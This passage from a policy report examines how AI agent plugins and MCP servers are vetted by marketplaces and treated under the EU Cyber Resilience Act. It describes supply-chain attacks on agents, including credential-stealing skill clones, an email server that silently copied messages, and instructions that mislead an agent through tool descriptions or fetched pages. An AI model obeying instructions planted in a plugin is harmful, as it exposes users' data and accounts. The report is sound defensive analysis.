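| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
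| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Digital Matters could find no fix on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix. By 18 September none of the makers had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in the public CVE catalogue, which many companies use to decide what to patch. A company that relied on advisories or the catalogue would not have known it needed to update.

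AIR's claim that the flaw affected "millions of agents" refers to agents that were exposed, not attacks. The firm says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected. But AIR argues in its article that a marketplace cannot fully close the gap, because the agent performs the installation. This technical argument is sound regardless of AIR's commercial interest, and it means that a rule addressed only to marketplaces would not have covered this flaw.

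### What a rule would need to require

Approval should attach to an exact version, which the assessor identifies by a cryptographic fingerprint of every file in the plugin, including secondary documents. A name is not enough, since the Paperclip clones kept their names, and neither is a publisher's good record. Approval also has to fix the versions of other packages the plugin uses. Molecule AI, a vendor that found loosely specified dependencies in its own plugins, warns that these can bring in a malicious release published after the audit.

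The agent should then compare the installed files with the approved fingerprint and refuse to run them if they differ. The agent maker should be responsible for this check, because the plugin's author, the marketplace and the user can't perform it reliably. A maker that discovers its check was faulty should have to tell users. Such a notice would have made the Claude Code fix much more useful to companies that choose which updates to install.

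Updates need a new check in proportion to the change, but the number of altered lines is a poor measure, since a single line made postmark-mcp malicious. A better test is whether the update changes what the plugin can access, where it sends data, which outside code it uses or what it tells the agent to do. EU law has to make a similar distinction with its term "substantial modification". For skills, this distinction is hard to automate because editing the documentation may also change the agent's instructions.

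The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how many updates a person has to read. Suppose each of the 35,000 plugins in the earlier hypothetical marketplace changes once a month. That makes about 1,170 updates a day, which would take about 73 full-time reviewers at half an hour each. If software could compare versions and send only one update in twenty to a person, four reviewers would be enough. Users could keep the last approved version while an update waits for review. Security fixes would need a faster queue, but they would still need review, because otherwise attackers would label their updates as security fixes.

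Content that a plugin fetches while running must either be covered by the approval or be prohibited. AIR's skill could have included a copy of the setup documentation, which the fingerprint would then have covered. However, bundled documentation goes out of date, and many legitimate skills link to pages that their authors keep current. A total ban on fetching content would also be unworkable, because a calendar plugin has to fetch appointments. A rule could allow live data while forbidding new code and instructions, but a model may still follow an instruction contained in an appointment.

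This scheme works least well for remote MCP servers, because the agent has no installed program to check against a fingerprint. An assessor could instead approve the server's operator, on condition that the operator reports changes and allows unannounced tests of the live server. This approach depends on being able to enforce those conditions.

Withdrawing an approval has to affect copies that people have already installed. An agent could check its plugins against a list of withdrawn versions each time it starts and disable any that match. Some of the data for such a list already exists. For example, OSV's entry for postmark-mcp gives the package name and the first malicious version in machine-readable form.

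### Limiting permissions instead

Many security specialists would rather limit the damage a plugin can do than try to predict whether it will behave safely. Trent recommends running agents with reduced privileges in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and keeping long-lived credentials out of their reach. He also recommends pinning and verification, but limits have the advantage of constraining even a version that no one has reviewed.

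Current agents do little to guard against plugins that change after approval. Red Hat (2026) writes that Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox, and that users approve a plugin's installation but never separately approve the scripts and servers it later uses.

The Paperclip clones show how much limits on file and network access could achieve. On a Mac or Linux machine, the credential stealer searched 127 locations. Of these, 71 were in the user's home directory, which an agent confined to its project folder could not have read. The other 56 were inside the project, where a coding plugin often has good reason to look. Blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses would have protected the credentials there too, because the program could not have sent anything out.

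Neither limit would have stopped postmark-mcp. Its purpose was to send email, so it had legitimate access to every message, and it stole copies by adding a recipient to emails the user wanted to send. Koi points out that the agent saw only that each email had been sent successfully. A narrower permission might have helped, such as one that allowed the mail service to send only to recipients the user had confirmed. That would suit a plugin that writes to a few colleagues, but a company that sends thousands of invoices would soon turn off the restriction.

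Skills are also harder to confine than MCP servers. The operating system can restrict a local server separately from the agent, but a skill works through the agent, so the limits have to apply to the whole agent. If a user has connected a mailbox for one skill, a malicious weather skill in the same session may be able to use the mailbox too.

Permission checks can have the same kind of gap as Plugin4Shell. Claude Code's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for a flaw that let a file path change after the permission check, which could give the agent access outside the approved location.

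Limits can therefore replace more of the vetting for plugins that need less access. A plugin that only reformats text can run without a network connection or access to private files, so an automated scan may be enough. One that sends email or makes payments can do serious harm within its proper permissions, so someone has to review each version that changes how it uses those permissions. A rule could base the depth of review on the access a plugin requests, which would also give developers a reason to request less.

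## Review by plugin marketplaces

Agent makers already review some plugins in their marketplaces. Judging by their published policies, they check the files developers upload much more closely than the servers developers run.

### Anthropic's directory

In its directory, Anthropic lists bundles of files, which it calls plugins, and MCP servers, which it calls connectors. It accepts plugins only from GitHub and confirms that the submitter has write access to the repository, which must be public before the plugin goes live. The developer also answers questions about whether the plugin handles personal data, where it sends data and how long it keeps that data. An organisation can create at most ten submissions in 24 hours. One account uploaded 677 malicious packages to ClawHub, which would take 68 days under Anthropic's limit unless the attacker registered more organisations.

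Anthropic scans every new version of a plugin before it goes live. A version may pass, fail or be held for a human reviewer. If it fails the security scan, the developer usually learns the type of problem, for example that the plugin sends data to an undisclosed destination. Later versions must wait until a reviewer clears the plugin, and users keep the last published version in the meantime. By default, a reviewer also has to publish each version that passes, though Anthropic can waive this after the first version. Such a scan might have caught the line of code that turned postmark-mcp malicious, because it sent email to an address the developer had not disclosed.

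Connectors get a lighter check. Anthropic screens each one automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. It moves some of those it considers highly useful up to "Verified" after reviewers have tried every tool. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". The developer still runs the server and can change its tools at any time without a new submission, although a reviewer has to approve any edit to the tool names shown on the listing.

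The rules for both are stricter than the checks. Anthropic bans hidden or encoded instructions, the collection of conversation data that a plugin does not need, and any plugin that transfers money or cryptocurrency. It also forbids skills and servers from directing its model Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources. AIR's test skill would have broken that rule, because it sent agents to a web page for its setup steps. Another rule requires developers to own or control the domains their software connects to, but the skill would have met it because AIR controlled the page.

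A dishonest developer will ignore such rules unless someone enforces them. Anthropic's developer terms allow it to test any listing and remove it at any time for any reason, but do not oblige it to monitor listings. Developers must also cover Anthropic's losses if someone brings a claim over their plugin. This indemnity gives nothing to a user whose data has leaked, and it is worth little when the developer is a hobbyist without money or a criminal using a false name.

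### The malware check for Enterprise customers

Anthropic runs a separate malware check on skills and plugins that an organisation's own members upload. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for limiting this check to its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. The Team plan, sold to groups of 2 to 150, lacks the check, so a ten-person company that wants it would have to pay for 20 Enterprise seats. Novaknown concludes that everyone outside the Enterprise plan has to read the code themselves.

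Anthropic scans every version of a plugin in its public directory before anyone can install it from there, so that conclusion goes too far. The criticism holds for skills from elsewhere, such as a colleague, a GitHub page or ClawHub. Novaknown adds that administrators on the Team plan can see the names of skills employees create but can't open the files.

Enterprise customers do not get full coverage either. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reads each upload, usually within two minutes, and returns a pass, a warning or a failure. It does not scan MCP servers or anything the organisation installed before it switched scanning on. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, get no scans. Skills that a company uploads through Anthropic's API also go unscanned, according to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*.

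An administrator can allow a skill that failed the scan, but the permission covers only that version, and Claude scans the next one afresh. This limit is worth copying. Anthropic charges Enterprise customers nothing extra for the scans, so cost alone seems a weak reason to withhold them from smaller customers, who are less likely to have a security team.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI asks more of developers before it lists a plugin. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must verify a personal or business identity and, if the plugin has an MCP server, prove that they control its domain. They must then give the review team a test account with sample data, a video and eight test cases. Five test cases show what the plugin should do, and three are requests it should decline, such as asking a notes plugin to transfer $100. Plugins that contain only skills don't need the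 test cases or the video, but their skills must still pass a scan.

After launch, OpenAI also scans each hosted server daily and compares its tools with the approved ones. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, users keep the approved description while the developer fixes the problem or appeals. This guards against a server rewriting the descriptions that the model reads, which can mislead an agent.

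However, the daily scan can miss changes in a server's behavior, because OpenAI holds back only changes to a tool's metadata, such as its name, description and schema. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, its author could have added the hidden copy to every email without altering any metadata. To notice the change, OpenAI would have had to send test emails and check for recipients it had not chosen, which works only if the server treats test accounts like any others.

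OpenAI does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, into its directory. It suggests that developers distribute these plugins for manual installation instead. This keeps a risky feature out of the directory, but users who want these plugins have to install them without OpenAI's review.

Microsoft's closest equivalent is the marketplace for extensions to its code editor, VS Code. According to Novaknown, Microsoft scans every extension for malware, signs it on publication and, after blocking a bad one, uninstalls it from users' machines. It does this free for every user. Automatic removal would have helped with both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones, which stayed on people's computers after disappearing from the marketplace. Anthropic is vaguer about removal, saying that when a developer withdraws a plugin, installed copies stop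 receiving updates and "may be removed".

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It stores descriptions of MCP servers and where to find them, but not the servers' code. In its launch announcement, the project that maintains MCP presented the registry as a single upstream source from which companies and other marketplaces could build their own catalogues (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

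To publish in the MCP Registry, a developer must prove ownership of a name through a GitHub account or a web domain. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning to package registries such as npm upstream and to marketplaces such as GitHub's own MCP registry downstream. They remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with known security vulnerabilities. In their moderation policy, they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

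This division of labour makes some sense for a local server published on npm, because npm scans the package. A remote server has no package for npm to scan, so nobody checks it if the marketplace that copies its listing also assumes that someone else has.

When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted but normally leave its description available, and sites that copied the listing may or may not drop it. In its terms, the MCP Registry (2025) disclaims responsibility for the safety of any server and recommends that users evaluate each one themselves.

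| | To get listed | When the plugin changes | Removal and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plugins | Access to the repository, automated scan, release by a reviewer | Scans each version | Can remove at any time; accepts no obligation to monitor |
| Anthropic, connectors | Automated scan; reviewers try the tools of some | Developer can change tools without resubmitting | Same terms |
| OpenAI | Verified identity, automated checks, review | Checks each new package; scans hosted servers daily | Holds back flagged tool changes; developers can appeal |
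| MCP Registry | Proof of ownership of a name | Leaves security scanning to others | Removes malware but not vulnerable servers; gives no warranties |

### OX Security's test of eleven marketplaces

In April 2026 OX Security tested eleven MCP registries by submitting a malicious entry. The firm's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine accepted it. Its *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine did so without any review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry.

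The result is good evidence that many marketplaces had no effective check on submissions at the time, but weaker evidence of how well marketplaces that do review plugins would perform. Nine marketplaces accepted the entry and one blocked it, which leaves one unexplained. The entry may still have been waiting there, or may have failed for a reason unrelated to security. OX counted acceptances, so the test does not show how many people would have installed the entry or how soon an operator would have removed it. Box, a cloud storage company, describes the entry as a proof of concept, which may give a scanner less to find than working malware would. One entry per marketplace is also too few to measure an error rate.

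OX sells security software, and its marketplace test was a small part of a report mainly about a weakness in how MCP software starts local servers. The weakness can let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. OX asked Anthropic to change the protocol's official software, but Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was intended and that developers are responsible for filtering the input. Marketplaces can reduce this risk by screening entries, but they can't remove it.

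OX Security advises users to install servers only from official directories, such as "the official GitHub MCP Registry". GitHub's registry blocked the test entry, but the similarly named official MCP Registry warns users to expect almost no moderation. A company that told its staff to use "the official registry" could easily send them to the wrong one.

### Who governs the format

Anthropic has transferred the Agent Skills format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that hosts shared standards for agents, so Anthropic no longer decides alone what a skill file must contain. Competing agent makers may be more willing to build on a format that a rival does not control, and a common format lets one scanner read skills written for many agents.

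The foundation could also make vetting easier by changing the format to require authors to declare which files, accounts and web addresses a skill uses. A marketplace could then compare the declaration with what the skill does, and an agent could block access to anything undeclared.

The transfer does not mean that anyone at the foundation reads skills before people install them. Each marketplace still sets its own rules, and users gain no new claim against anyone when a skill steals their data. Anthropic had earlier given MCP to the same foundation, in December 2025, and in May 2026 the protocol's official registry still advised users to assume minimal moderation. If a skill follows a foundation's standard, a company can expect the file to load but still doesn't know whether it is safe.

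### The British code for app stores

Phone makers faced a similar problem with apps, and the British government has written down what it expects of the companies that run app stores. Its Code of Practice for App Store Operators and App Developers dates from December 2022, before either MCP or the skill format existed. The code asks operators to:

- publish their security and privacy requirements;
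- check apps and updates against those requirements before approving them, and publish an overview of the checks;
- give users and security researchers a way to report malicious apps;
- withdraw an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious;
- tell developers why they rejected an app and what would have to change.

The code is voluntary. Ignoring it is not itself illegal, though an operator that does so may still breach other laws, such as data protection law. Operators do not have to report publicly how far they comply. Neither Anthropic's directory policy nor OpenAI's submission guide mentions the code. It is still a fair standard for judging plugin marketplaces, because it is short and contains nothing unusual for a large app store.

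Anthropic's directory and the official MCP Registry compare with it as follows:

| The code asks for | Anthropic's directory | Official MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Published requirements | Yes | Partly: publishes what it removes, but tolerates vulnerable servers |
| Checks before listing | Yes, though light for most connectors | Only of the publisher's right to the name |
| Checks on updates | Yes for plugins, no for connectors' tools | No security scan |
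| A published overview of checks | Yes | Yes, including that it leaves scanning to others |
| A way to report malicious entries | Terms allow removal after complaints but set out no channel | Yes, through GitHub |
| Removal within 48 hours | No deadline in its terms | No deadline in its policy |
| Reasons for a rejection | Yes, with an appeal | Appeals through GitHub; no commitment to give reasons |

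Anthropic's process for plugins meets most of the code, but its process for connectors falls short on updates, where plugins have failed most often. Leaving a remote server uninspected is riskier for a connector than for a phone app. A phone app's server usually reaches only what the app itself can reach, whereas a connector's server can send instructions to an agent that also has access to the user's other accounts. So the fact that app store review is useful without inspecting servers does not show that the same is true of connector review.

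The MCP Registry's maintainers are open about what it does, but it does very little of the checking that the code calls for. They could fairly object that they run an index rather than a store, and that volunteers can't review thousands of servers. That is a good defence when users get servers through a marketplace that does its own checks, but not when an agent installs them directly from the registry.

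The code's 48-hour deadline is also less demanding than it looks, because it starts when the operator confirms that an app is malicious. Vercel met it comfortably with the Paperclip clones, although by then the skills had been malicious for three weeks. A code for plugin marketplaces would need a second deadline, such as requiring the operator to rescan every listing within a day of any change to it or to the pages it relies on.

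### The case for operator review

A marketplace operator can act faster than anyone else because it can remove a plugin from its catalogue without asking the author or a court. It also sees every version of the files it hosts or tracks, whereas an outside laboratory sees only the version that a developer pays it to test. The operator can also identify which users are at risk. Anthropic, for example, shows developers how many accounts have installed their plugin and what share of them use each version, and it could use the same data to warn only the users who have a bad version.

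Operator review is also cheap for plugin authors. Anthropic says a listing is free and always will be. The operator pays for the review and can recover the cost from subscriptions, so a hobbyist who gives a plugin away pays nothing.

However, marketplace operators can't remove a malicious plugin until someone notices it, and in the cases of postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones, an outside security firm noticed first. Operators also see only what passes through their own marketplace. Anthropic, for example, lets users add any connector by its web address, even one its directory doesn't list. Apple can enforce its rules in most countries because iPhone users can't easily install apps from outside its store, but agent users can usually get plugins from elsewhere. Strict rules may therefore push developers to distribute their plugins elsewhere instead of improving them.

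### The case against it

Critics of operator review point to a conflict of interest, since each rejection shrinks the marketplace's catalogue. Free listings reduce this conflict, because the operator earns no fee for approving a plugin. But a company that sells subscriptions to an agent still profits when its agent connects to more services than rival agents do. This incentive probably does little to keep obvious malware listed, because malware is bad for business. It matters more for popular but carelessly built plugins, because rejecting one hurts the business immediately, while the harm from approving it may never become public.

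Operators may also favour their own products or those of their partners. Anthropic says it has one review process for everyone, with no preferred connectors and no faster track. This is hard to reconcile with its Verified label, which gives a connector a checkmark, different treatment in the directory and access to some features. Developers can't apply for the label. Anthropic's automated assessment picks candidates by how useful they are to its users. Popular connectors are likely to do well on that measure, and because Anthropic also bases ranking on usage, established connectors may keep their lead.

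Selecting connectors by usefulness directs reviewers to those that could harm many people, but it ignores how much access each connector has. A little-used connector that can read a law firm's entire mailbox may deserve a closer look than a popular one that reports the weather.

Some rules can serve both safety and the operator's commercial interests. Anthropic forbids plugins to extract data from Claude's memory or chat history. This protects users from data theft, but also makes it harder for a competitor to offer a plugin that moves a customer's history to another service. An outsider can't tell from the rule how much weight Anthropic gave to each effect. Such rules would be easier to judge if marketplaces published their reasons for rejecting plugins.

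The main weakness of operator review is that operators owe little to anyone else. Anthropic tells developers that it has no obligation to monitor their software, and the MCP Registry's maintainers disclaim responsibility altogether. Someone whose private email leaks because a correspondent's agent ran a bad plugin has no contract with either operator. Legislators could change this, and in the EU a marketplace would have duties of its own if the law treats it as a "distributor". Large customers could also negotiate better terms, but only for themselves.

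A less drastic remedy is to leave daily review with operators and have others test how well they do it. Independent testers could submit harmless imitations of known attacks to each marketplace at unannounced times, and publish how many it caught and how quickly. OX's test was a rough version of this. Testers would need permission, however. The MCP Registry prohibits developers from sharing malicious content "even in good faith or for research purposes", so researchers can't test whether the rule is enforced without breaking it. The scheme would have to protect authorised testers and require them to withdraw their entries before users install them. It would cost far less than a paid laboratory test of every plugin, and operators would pay for it rather than hobbyists.

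## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: which plugins it covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, is binding, unlike the voluntary British code. It applies to hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the supplier is based, and makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their products, including after the sale. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Legislators finished the text shortly before Anthropic released MCP, so plugins have to fit definitions written for apps and connected devices.

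The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on those definitions on 27 July 2026. The guidance contains 67 practical examples but is not binding, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu, the guidance still had to be translated into every EU language before it could be formally adopted. The law firm Lewis Silkin still expects national market surveillance authorities to follow it.

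The Act covers a plugin only if it is software, has a data connection and reaches users through a commercial activity. Who has to comply then depends on who its manufacturer is.

### Software on the user's side

The Act applies to any "product with digital elements", which Article 3(1) defines as a software or hardware product together with any remote data processing it depends on. Under the July guidance, software is such a product if a user obtains it and runs it on their own system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that this includes browser extensions, which are the nearest equivalent to agent plugins because third parties write them to extend a larger program and they often run with that program's access. A local MCP server and a script in a skill both meet this test.

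A plugin on a marketplace is a separate product from the agent. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats modules with separate functions as standalone products if the supplier offers them separately. An agent maker is therefore not responsible for every plugin that works with its agent.

### Skills made only of written instructions

Article 3(4) defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer ...". It is unclear whether a skill written entirely in English meets that definition. No court or authority appears to have ruled on the question, and the law firms' accounts of the July guidance include no example involving instructions for an AI model.

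The case against rests on the ordinary meaning of "computer code". The Commission explained in its March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), that code could be machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which consists of instructions "written in a programming language". The final text keeps both categories, according to a summary by cyberresilienceact.eu. English is not a programming language, and a skill that tells an agent to check two calendars before proposing a meeting time resembles a staff handbook more than a program. A wider definition would also be hard to limit, because agents sometimes follow instructions in emails and web pages, and few people would want the law to treat those as software.

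The case for treating a skill as software is that it gives a computer orders, which the language model carries out. In *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the law firm BCLP reads the definition of software broadly, as covering every piece of code that "enables orders to be given to a computer". The Commission's draft treated interpreted code like compiled code and gave an example of source code supplied in a text file, so a skill's plain-text format does not exclude it. A skill also differs from an email or web page because its author writes it specifically for an agent to load.

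The Act's purpose, as set out in its explanatory recitals, also supports this view. Recital 8 calls for technology-neutral requirements, and Recital 9 states that even less critical software can give an attacker a way into a larger system. Since most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's data contained no malicious code, a definition limited to conventional code could miss many dangerous plugins.

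The narrow reading is still more likely to prevail. BCLP's broad description refers to a "piece of code", and a court would have to read "code" very broadly to include English prose. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not help either side much. The Commission's draft noted that the directive does not treat information as a product, but the directive also excludes mere source code, which the Cyber Resilience Act covers.

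Many apparently text-only skills may contain code. A terminal command, like the one ClawHavoc gave Mac users, is source code even in the middle of an English paragraph. The March draft exempted sample code in tutorials, but calling the command an example would be a weak defence if the agent is supposed to run it.

Excluding prose would also encourage sellers to remove code from their plugins. Someone who sells a skill with a script could replace the script with an instruction telling the agent to write one each time. The plugin would do much the same job less predictably, and its author could argue that the Act no longer applied. The Commission could address this in further guidance, but it cannot change the definition.

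### Data connections

Few plugins will fail the second test. Under Article 2(1), the Act covers a product only if its intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Recital 9 lists several kinds of software connection, including network sockets, pipes, files and application programming interfaces. A local MCP server typically exchanges messages with the agent through a pipe, and a skill's script often reads or writes files.

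Orrick reports that the guidance requires the sender to encode information deliberately and the receiver to be able to decode it. This excludes an electrical signal that only switches a device on, but not the messages between an agent and its plugins. Even a plugin that only reformats text is likely to meet this requirement, because it sends its output to an agent that is usually connected to a network.

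### Commercial supply and open source

Many plugins are free, so the third test matters more. Article 3(22) covers both free and paid products if the supplier provides them "in the course of a commercial activity". Recital 15 gives several signs of such an activity besides charging a price, including an intention to make money from other services through the software.

That sign could bring many free plugins under the Act. Suppose an accounting company charges for its online service and gives away a plugin that lets agents read customers' accounts. The company is probably supplying the plugin commercially, because it helps to sell the service. A hobbyist who writes a similar plugin for the same service and earns nothing from it is probably not supplying it commercially. Plugins that a company writes only for its own staff are also outside the Act, because the company never places them on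 the market.

Free and open-source software has a clearer exemption. To qualify under Article 3(48), a plugin needs openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A repository open only to paying customers does not qualify. A skill in a public GitHub repository with no licence does not qualify either, because readers have no general right to modify or redistribute it. The skill's author could still argue that publishing it was a hobby rather than a commercial activity.

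Recital 18 of the Act excludes open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise. Accounts of the July guidance by Orrick, Lewis Silkin and the law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its *Data and Cyber Update* (2026), show where the Commission draws the line:

| | Counts as monetising | Does not count by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Charging for the plugin | Offering a free community version alongside a paid one |
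| Other business | Using the plugin to make money from another product or service | Offering optional paid support, training or consultancy |
| Personal data | Requiring users' data for unrelated purposes | Requiring data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability |
| Donations | Making access or updates depend on a donation | Including a donation link, even if donations exceed costs |

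Recital 15 lists donations above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, but it also says that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. In its guidance, the Commission gives more weight to the second statement, which should reassure hobbyists who accept donations.

Under recital 18, an open-source project does not become commercial merely because manufacturers fund it or contribute code. A company can therefore help pay for the upkeep of a free MCP server without making it a commercial product.

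The malicious plugins described earlier fit this test poorly, since postmark-mcp and ClawHavoc's skills were free. A market surveillance authority could argue that their developers were exploiting personal data for profit, but recital 15 refers to suppliers who require data processing as a condition of use, and these developers took the data secretly. The Act is better suited to careless commercial developers than to criminals who publish free plugins under false pretences.

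### Manufacturers, maintainers and stewards

A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. It can be a company or an individual, as CMS explains in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*. For a paid plugin, the manufacturer is usually the author. A marketplace does not become the manufacturer just by listing the plugin under the author's name.

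Bundling a plugin with an agent can change this. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. An agent maker that ships a third-party plugin inside its own agent would therefore be responsible for the combination. If the plugin is open source, Orrick notes, the agent maker does not take over responsibility for the plugin's own compliance, but must still exercise due diligence when choosing and integrating it. If users instead add the plugin from a directory, the agent maker has a good argument that it has not integrated anything.

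Responsibility for an open-source project falls on its maintainers, the people or organisations that publish it and control its development and releases. Contributors who only supply code are not responsible. Permission to change the repository alone does not make someone a maintainer, as the security firm SCHUTZWERK explains in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). For example, a volunteer who fixes a script in someone else's skill does not become responsible for it. Someone who independently publishes a copy of the skill controls that copy's releases, and would be its manufacturer if they monetised it.

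The Act also creates a separate category for organisations that look after open-source software without selling it. Under Article 3(14), quoted in OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, an open-source software steward must:

- be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, and not the manufacturer;
- aim to support the development of specific open-source products systematically and over a sustained period;
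- support products intended for commercial activities;
- ensure that those products remain viable.

Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. An individual can't be a steward, however important the project. A marketplace that lists thousands of unrelated skills probably isn't one either, although hosting source code and providing development infrastructure can count as support. The definition refers to support for "specific" products, and such a marketplace does not usually take responsibility for the development and survival of each skill.

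An organisation can have different roles for different products. According to Orrick, a legal person that offers free and paid versions of open-source software has steward obligations for the free version and is the manufacturer of the paid one. An individual who does the same has no obligations under the Act for the free version. According to the *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, a steward can later become a manufacturer by monetising the software, but this does not make it the manufacturer of earlier versions.

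Some open-source projects have neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Thousands of companies could use a popular MCP server maintained by three volunteers with no organisation behind them, and nobody would have duties under the Act for the server itself. A company that builds the server into a commercial product would have to check it, but a company that only installs it for its staff would not have this manufacturer's duty.

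### Hosted servers and remote data processing

A remote MCP server raises a different problem because the user never receives the program. The Commission's March draft guidance referred to making software available "for download or remote access", which left some doubt about whether the Act covered hosted services. In a passage of the final guidance that Lewis Silkin quotes, the Commission clarifies that giving users access to a program on a remote machine does not by itself make the program a product under the Act.

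A remote MCP server sends its tool descriptions to the user's side, but this probably doesn't make it a product under the Act. The guidance does not treat websites as products, although it acknowledges that they also run to a limited extent on users' devices.

The exception is remote data processing that belongs to another product. SCHUTZWERK sets out the guidance's three conditions, all of which must hold:

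1. The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions, which need not be its main one.
3. The product's manufacturer designed and developed the processing software, or had it developed under its responsibility.

For example, if a smart thermostat's manufacturer writes the cloud software that lets owners change the temperature from their phones, the Act treats that software as part of the thermostat. This is true even if the manufacturer runs the software on computers rented from a cloud company, because the third condition concerns who developed the software.

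Suppose an agent can book meetings only through a calendar server run by an unrelated company. The first condition holds, and the second may hold if the agent maker presents booking meetings as one of the agent's functions. The third does not hold because the agent maker neither wrote nor commissioned the server, so the server is not part of the agent maker's product. It probably would be if the agent maker had built it.

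Reviewing a server is also different from developing it. For example, Anthropic's checks for its "Verified" label should not by themselves make a connector part of Anthropic's own product. Holding reviewers responsible as developers would discourage marketplaces from reviewing anything.

An agent maker may still have duties concerning an outside server that it builds into its agent. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* distinguishes remote processing within a product from outside dependencies and third-party components, which can require due diligence under Article 13(5). This duty gives the agent maker a reason to vet the servers it selects, but it is harder to apply when a user adds a server by typing in its web address.

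Suppose the author of the earlier calendar plugin sells its skill with a script that needs the author's own server. The skill with its script and the server are then probably one product under the Act. If the skill contains only prose, and prose is not software, there may be no local product for the server to belong to. Whether the Act covers the server could therefore depend on the unresolved question of whether English instructions count as software.

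### Four plugins compared

The following results assume that the hobbyist's skill and the foundation's server have open-source licences, that users run the foundation's server themselves, and that the paid local plugin includes a program. The subscription gives access to a remote server, and users install nothing.

| Plugin | Result | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's free text-only skill | Outside the Act | Article 3(22) with recital 18: no commercial supply |
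| Open-source MCP server kept by a foundation | Not a product on the market, but the foundation is probably a steward | Articles 3(14) and 24 |
| Paid plugin installed locally | Covered; the manufacturer is whoever markets it under their own name | Articles 2(1), 3(1) and 3(22) |
| Hosted MCP server sold by subscription | Generally outside the Act | Articles 3(1) and 3(2): neither a product nor part of one |

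Because the hobbyist's skill is free and open source, it is protected whether or not it counts as computer code. If the hobbyist starts charging two euros for it, that protection ends, and whether the Act covers the skill depends on whether it counts as computer code. A marketplace that introduces paid skills could therefore create many uncertain cases at once. Its sellers may be individuals who have never dealt with product law, and the price of a skill would often not pay for an hour of legal advice.

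The foundation may not meet the definition of a steward if it publishes the server and then stops supporting it. If a company puts the server into a commercial agent, it becomes the agent's manufacturer and must check the server as a component, while the foundation remains a steward of the free version. This division is sensible because the company earns the money and knows how its customers will use the server.

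The Act most clearly covers paid plugins that users install locally. It applies even if the seller is based outside the EU or moves part of the plugin to a cloud server that the seller also develops. To leave the Act's scope, a seller would have to move the whole plugin to a remote server, so that users had nothing to install.

The main weakness in the Act's coverage of plugins is that it tends to exclude remote servers, which are also the hardest plugins to vet. Coverage depends more on where a program runs than on what it can access. A subscription server that can read a company's entire mailbox is therefore generally not a regulated product, even though a cheap local program that reformats text is.

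Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive on network and information security, fills part of the gap. According to Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS 2 covers cloud services, including software provided over the internet, when the provider is at least a medium-sized company. Data protection law may also apply if a server handles personal data. But a two-person company could sell thousands of customers access to an MCP server and normally remain outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2's rules for cloud providers.

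## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties, assessors and enforcement

Suppose a two-person company in Toronto sells a calendar plugin for €20. Buyers install it on their own computers, where its MCP server reads their appointments and emails invitations. The Cyber Resilience Act covers this plugin, and the company counts as its manufacturer. If the company first offers the plugin in the EU on or after 11 December 2027, it must show that the plugin meets the Act's security requirements. In most cases, only the company itself checks this before the sale.

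### What the seller has to do

The company first assesses the plugin's security risks in writing. It can choose its own method, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not state the Commission's official position. The assessment must cover the plugin's intended purpose, other uses the company can reasonably foresee, and what needs protecting. In this example, it would cover the login token for the buyer's mailbox and the risk that a stranger's invitation contains instructions meant for the agent.

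The manufacturer can't use the cost of a fix as a reason to accept a serious risk. Orrick notes that the July guidance measures risk against the level of security the law requires, not against the manufacturer's budget or appetite for risk. If the manufacturer can't reduce a risk far enough, it may have to change what the plugin does.

Annex I of the Act contains the security requirements, in two parts. Part I concerns the product itself, which must have secure default settings, for example, and a way to receive security updates. The company can skip a requirement that does not apply to its plugin if it explains why in the risk assessment. Part II concerns what happens after the sale, and every manufacturer has to meet all of it. The company must:

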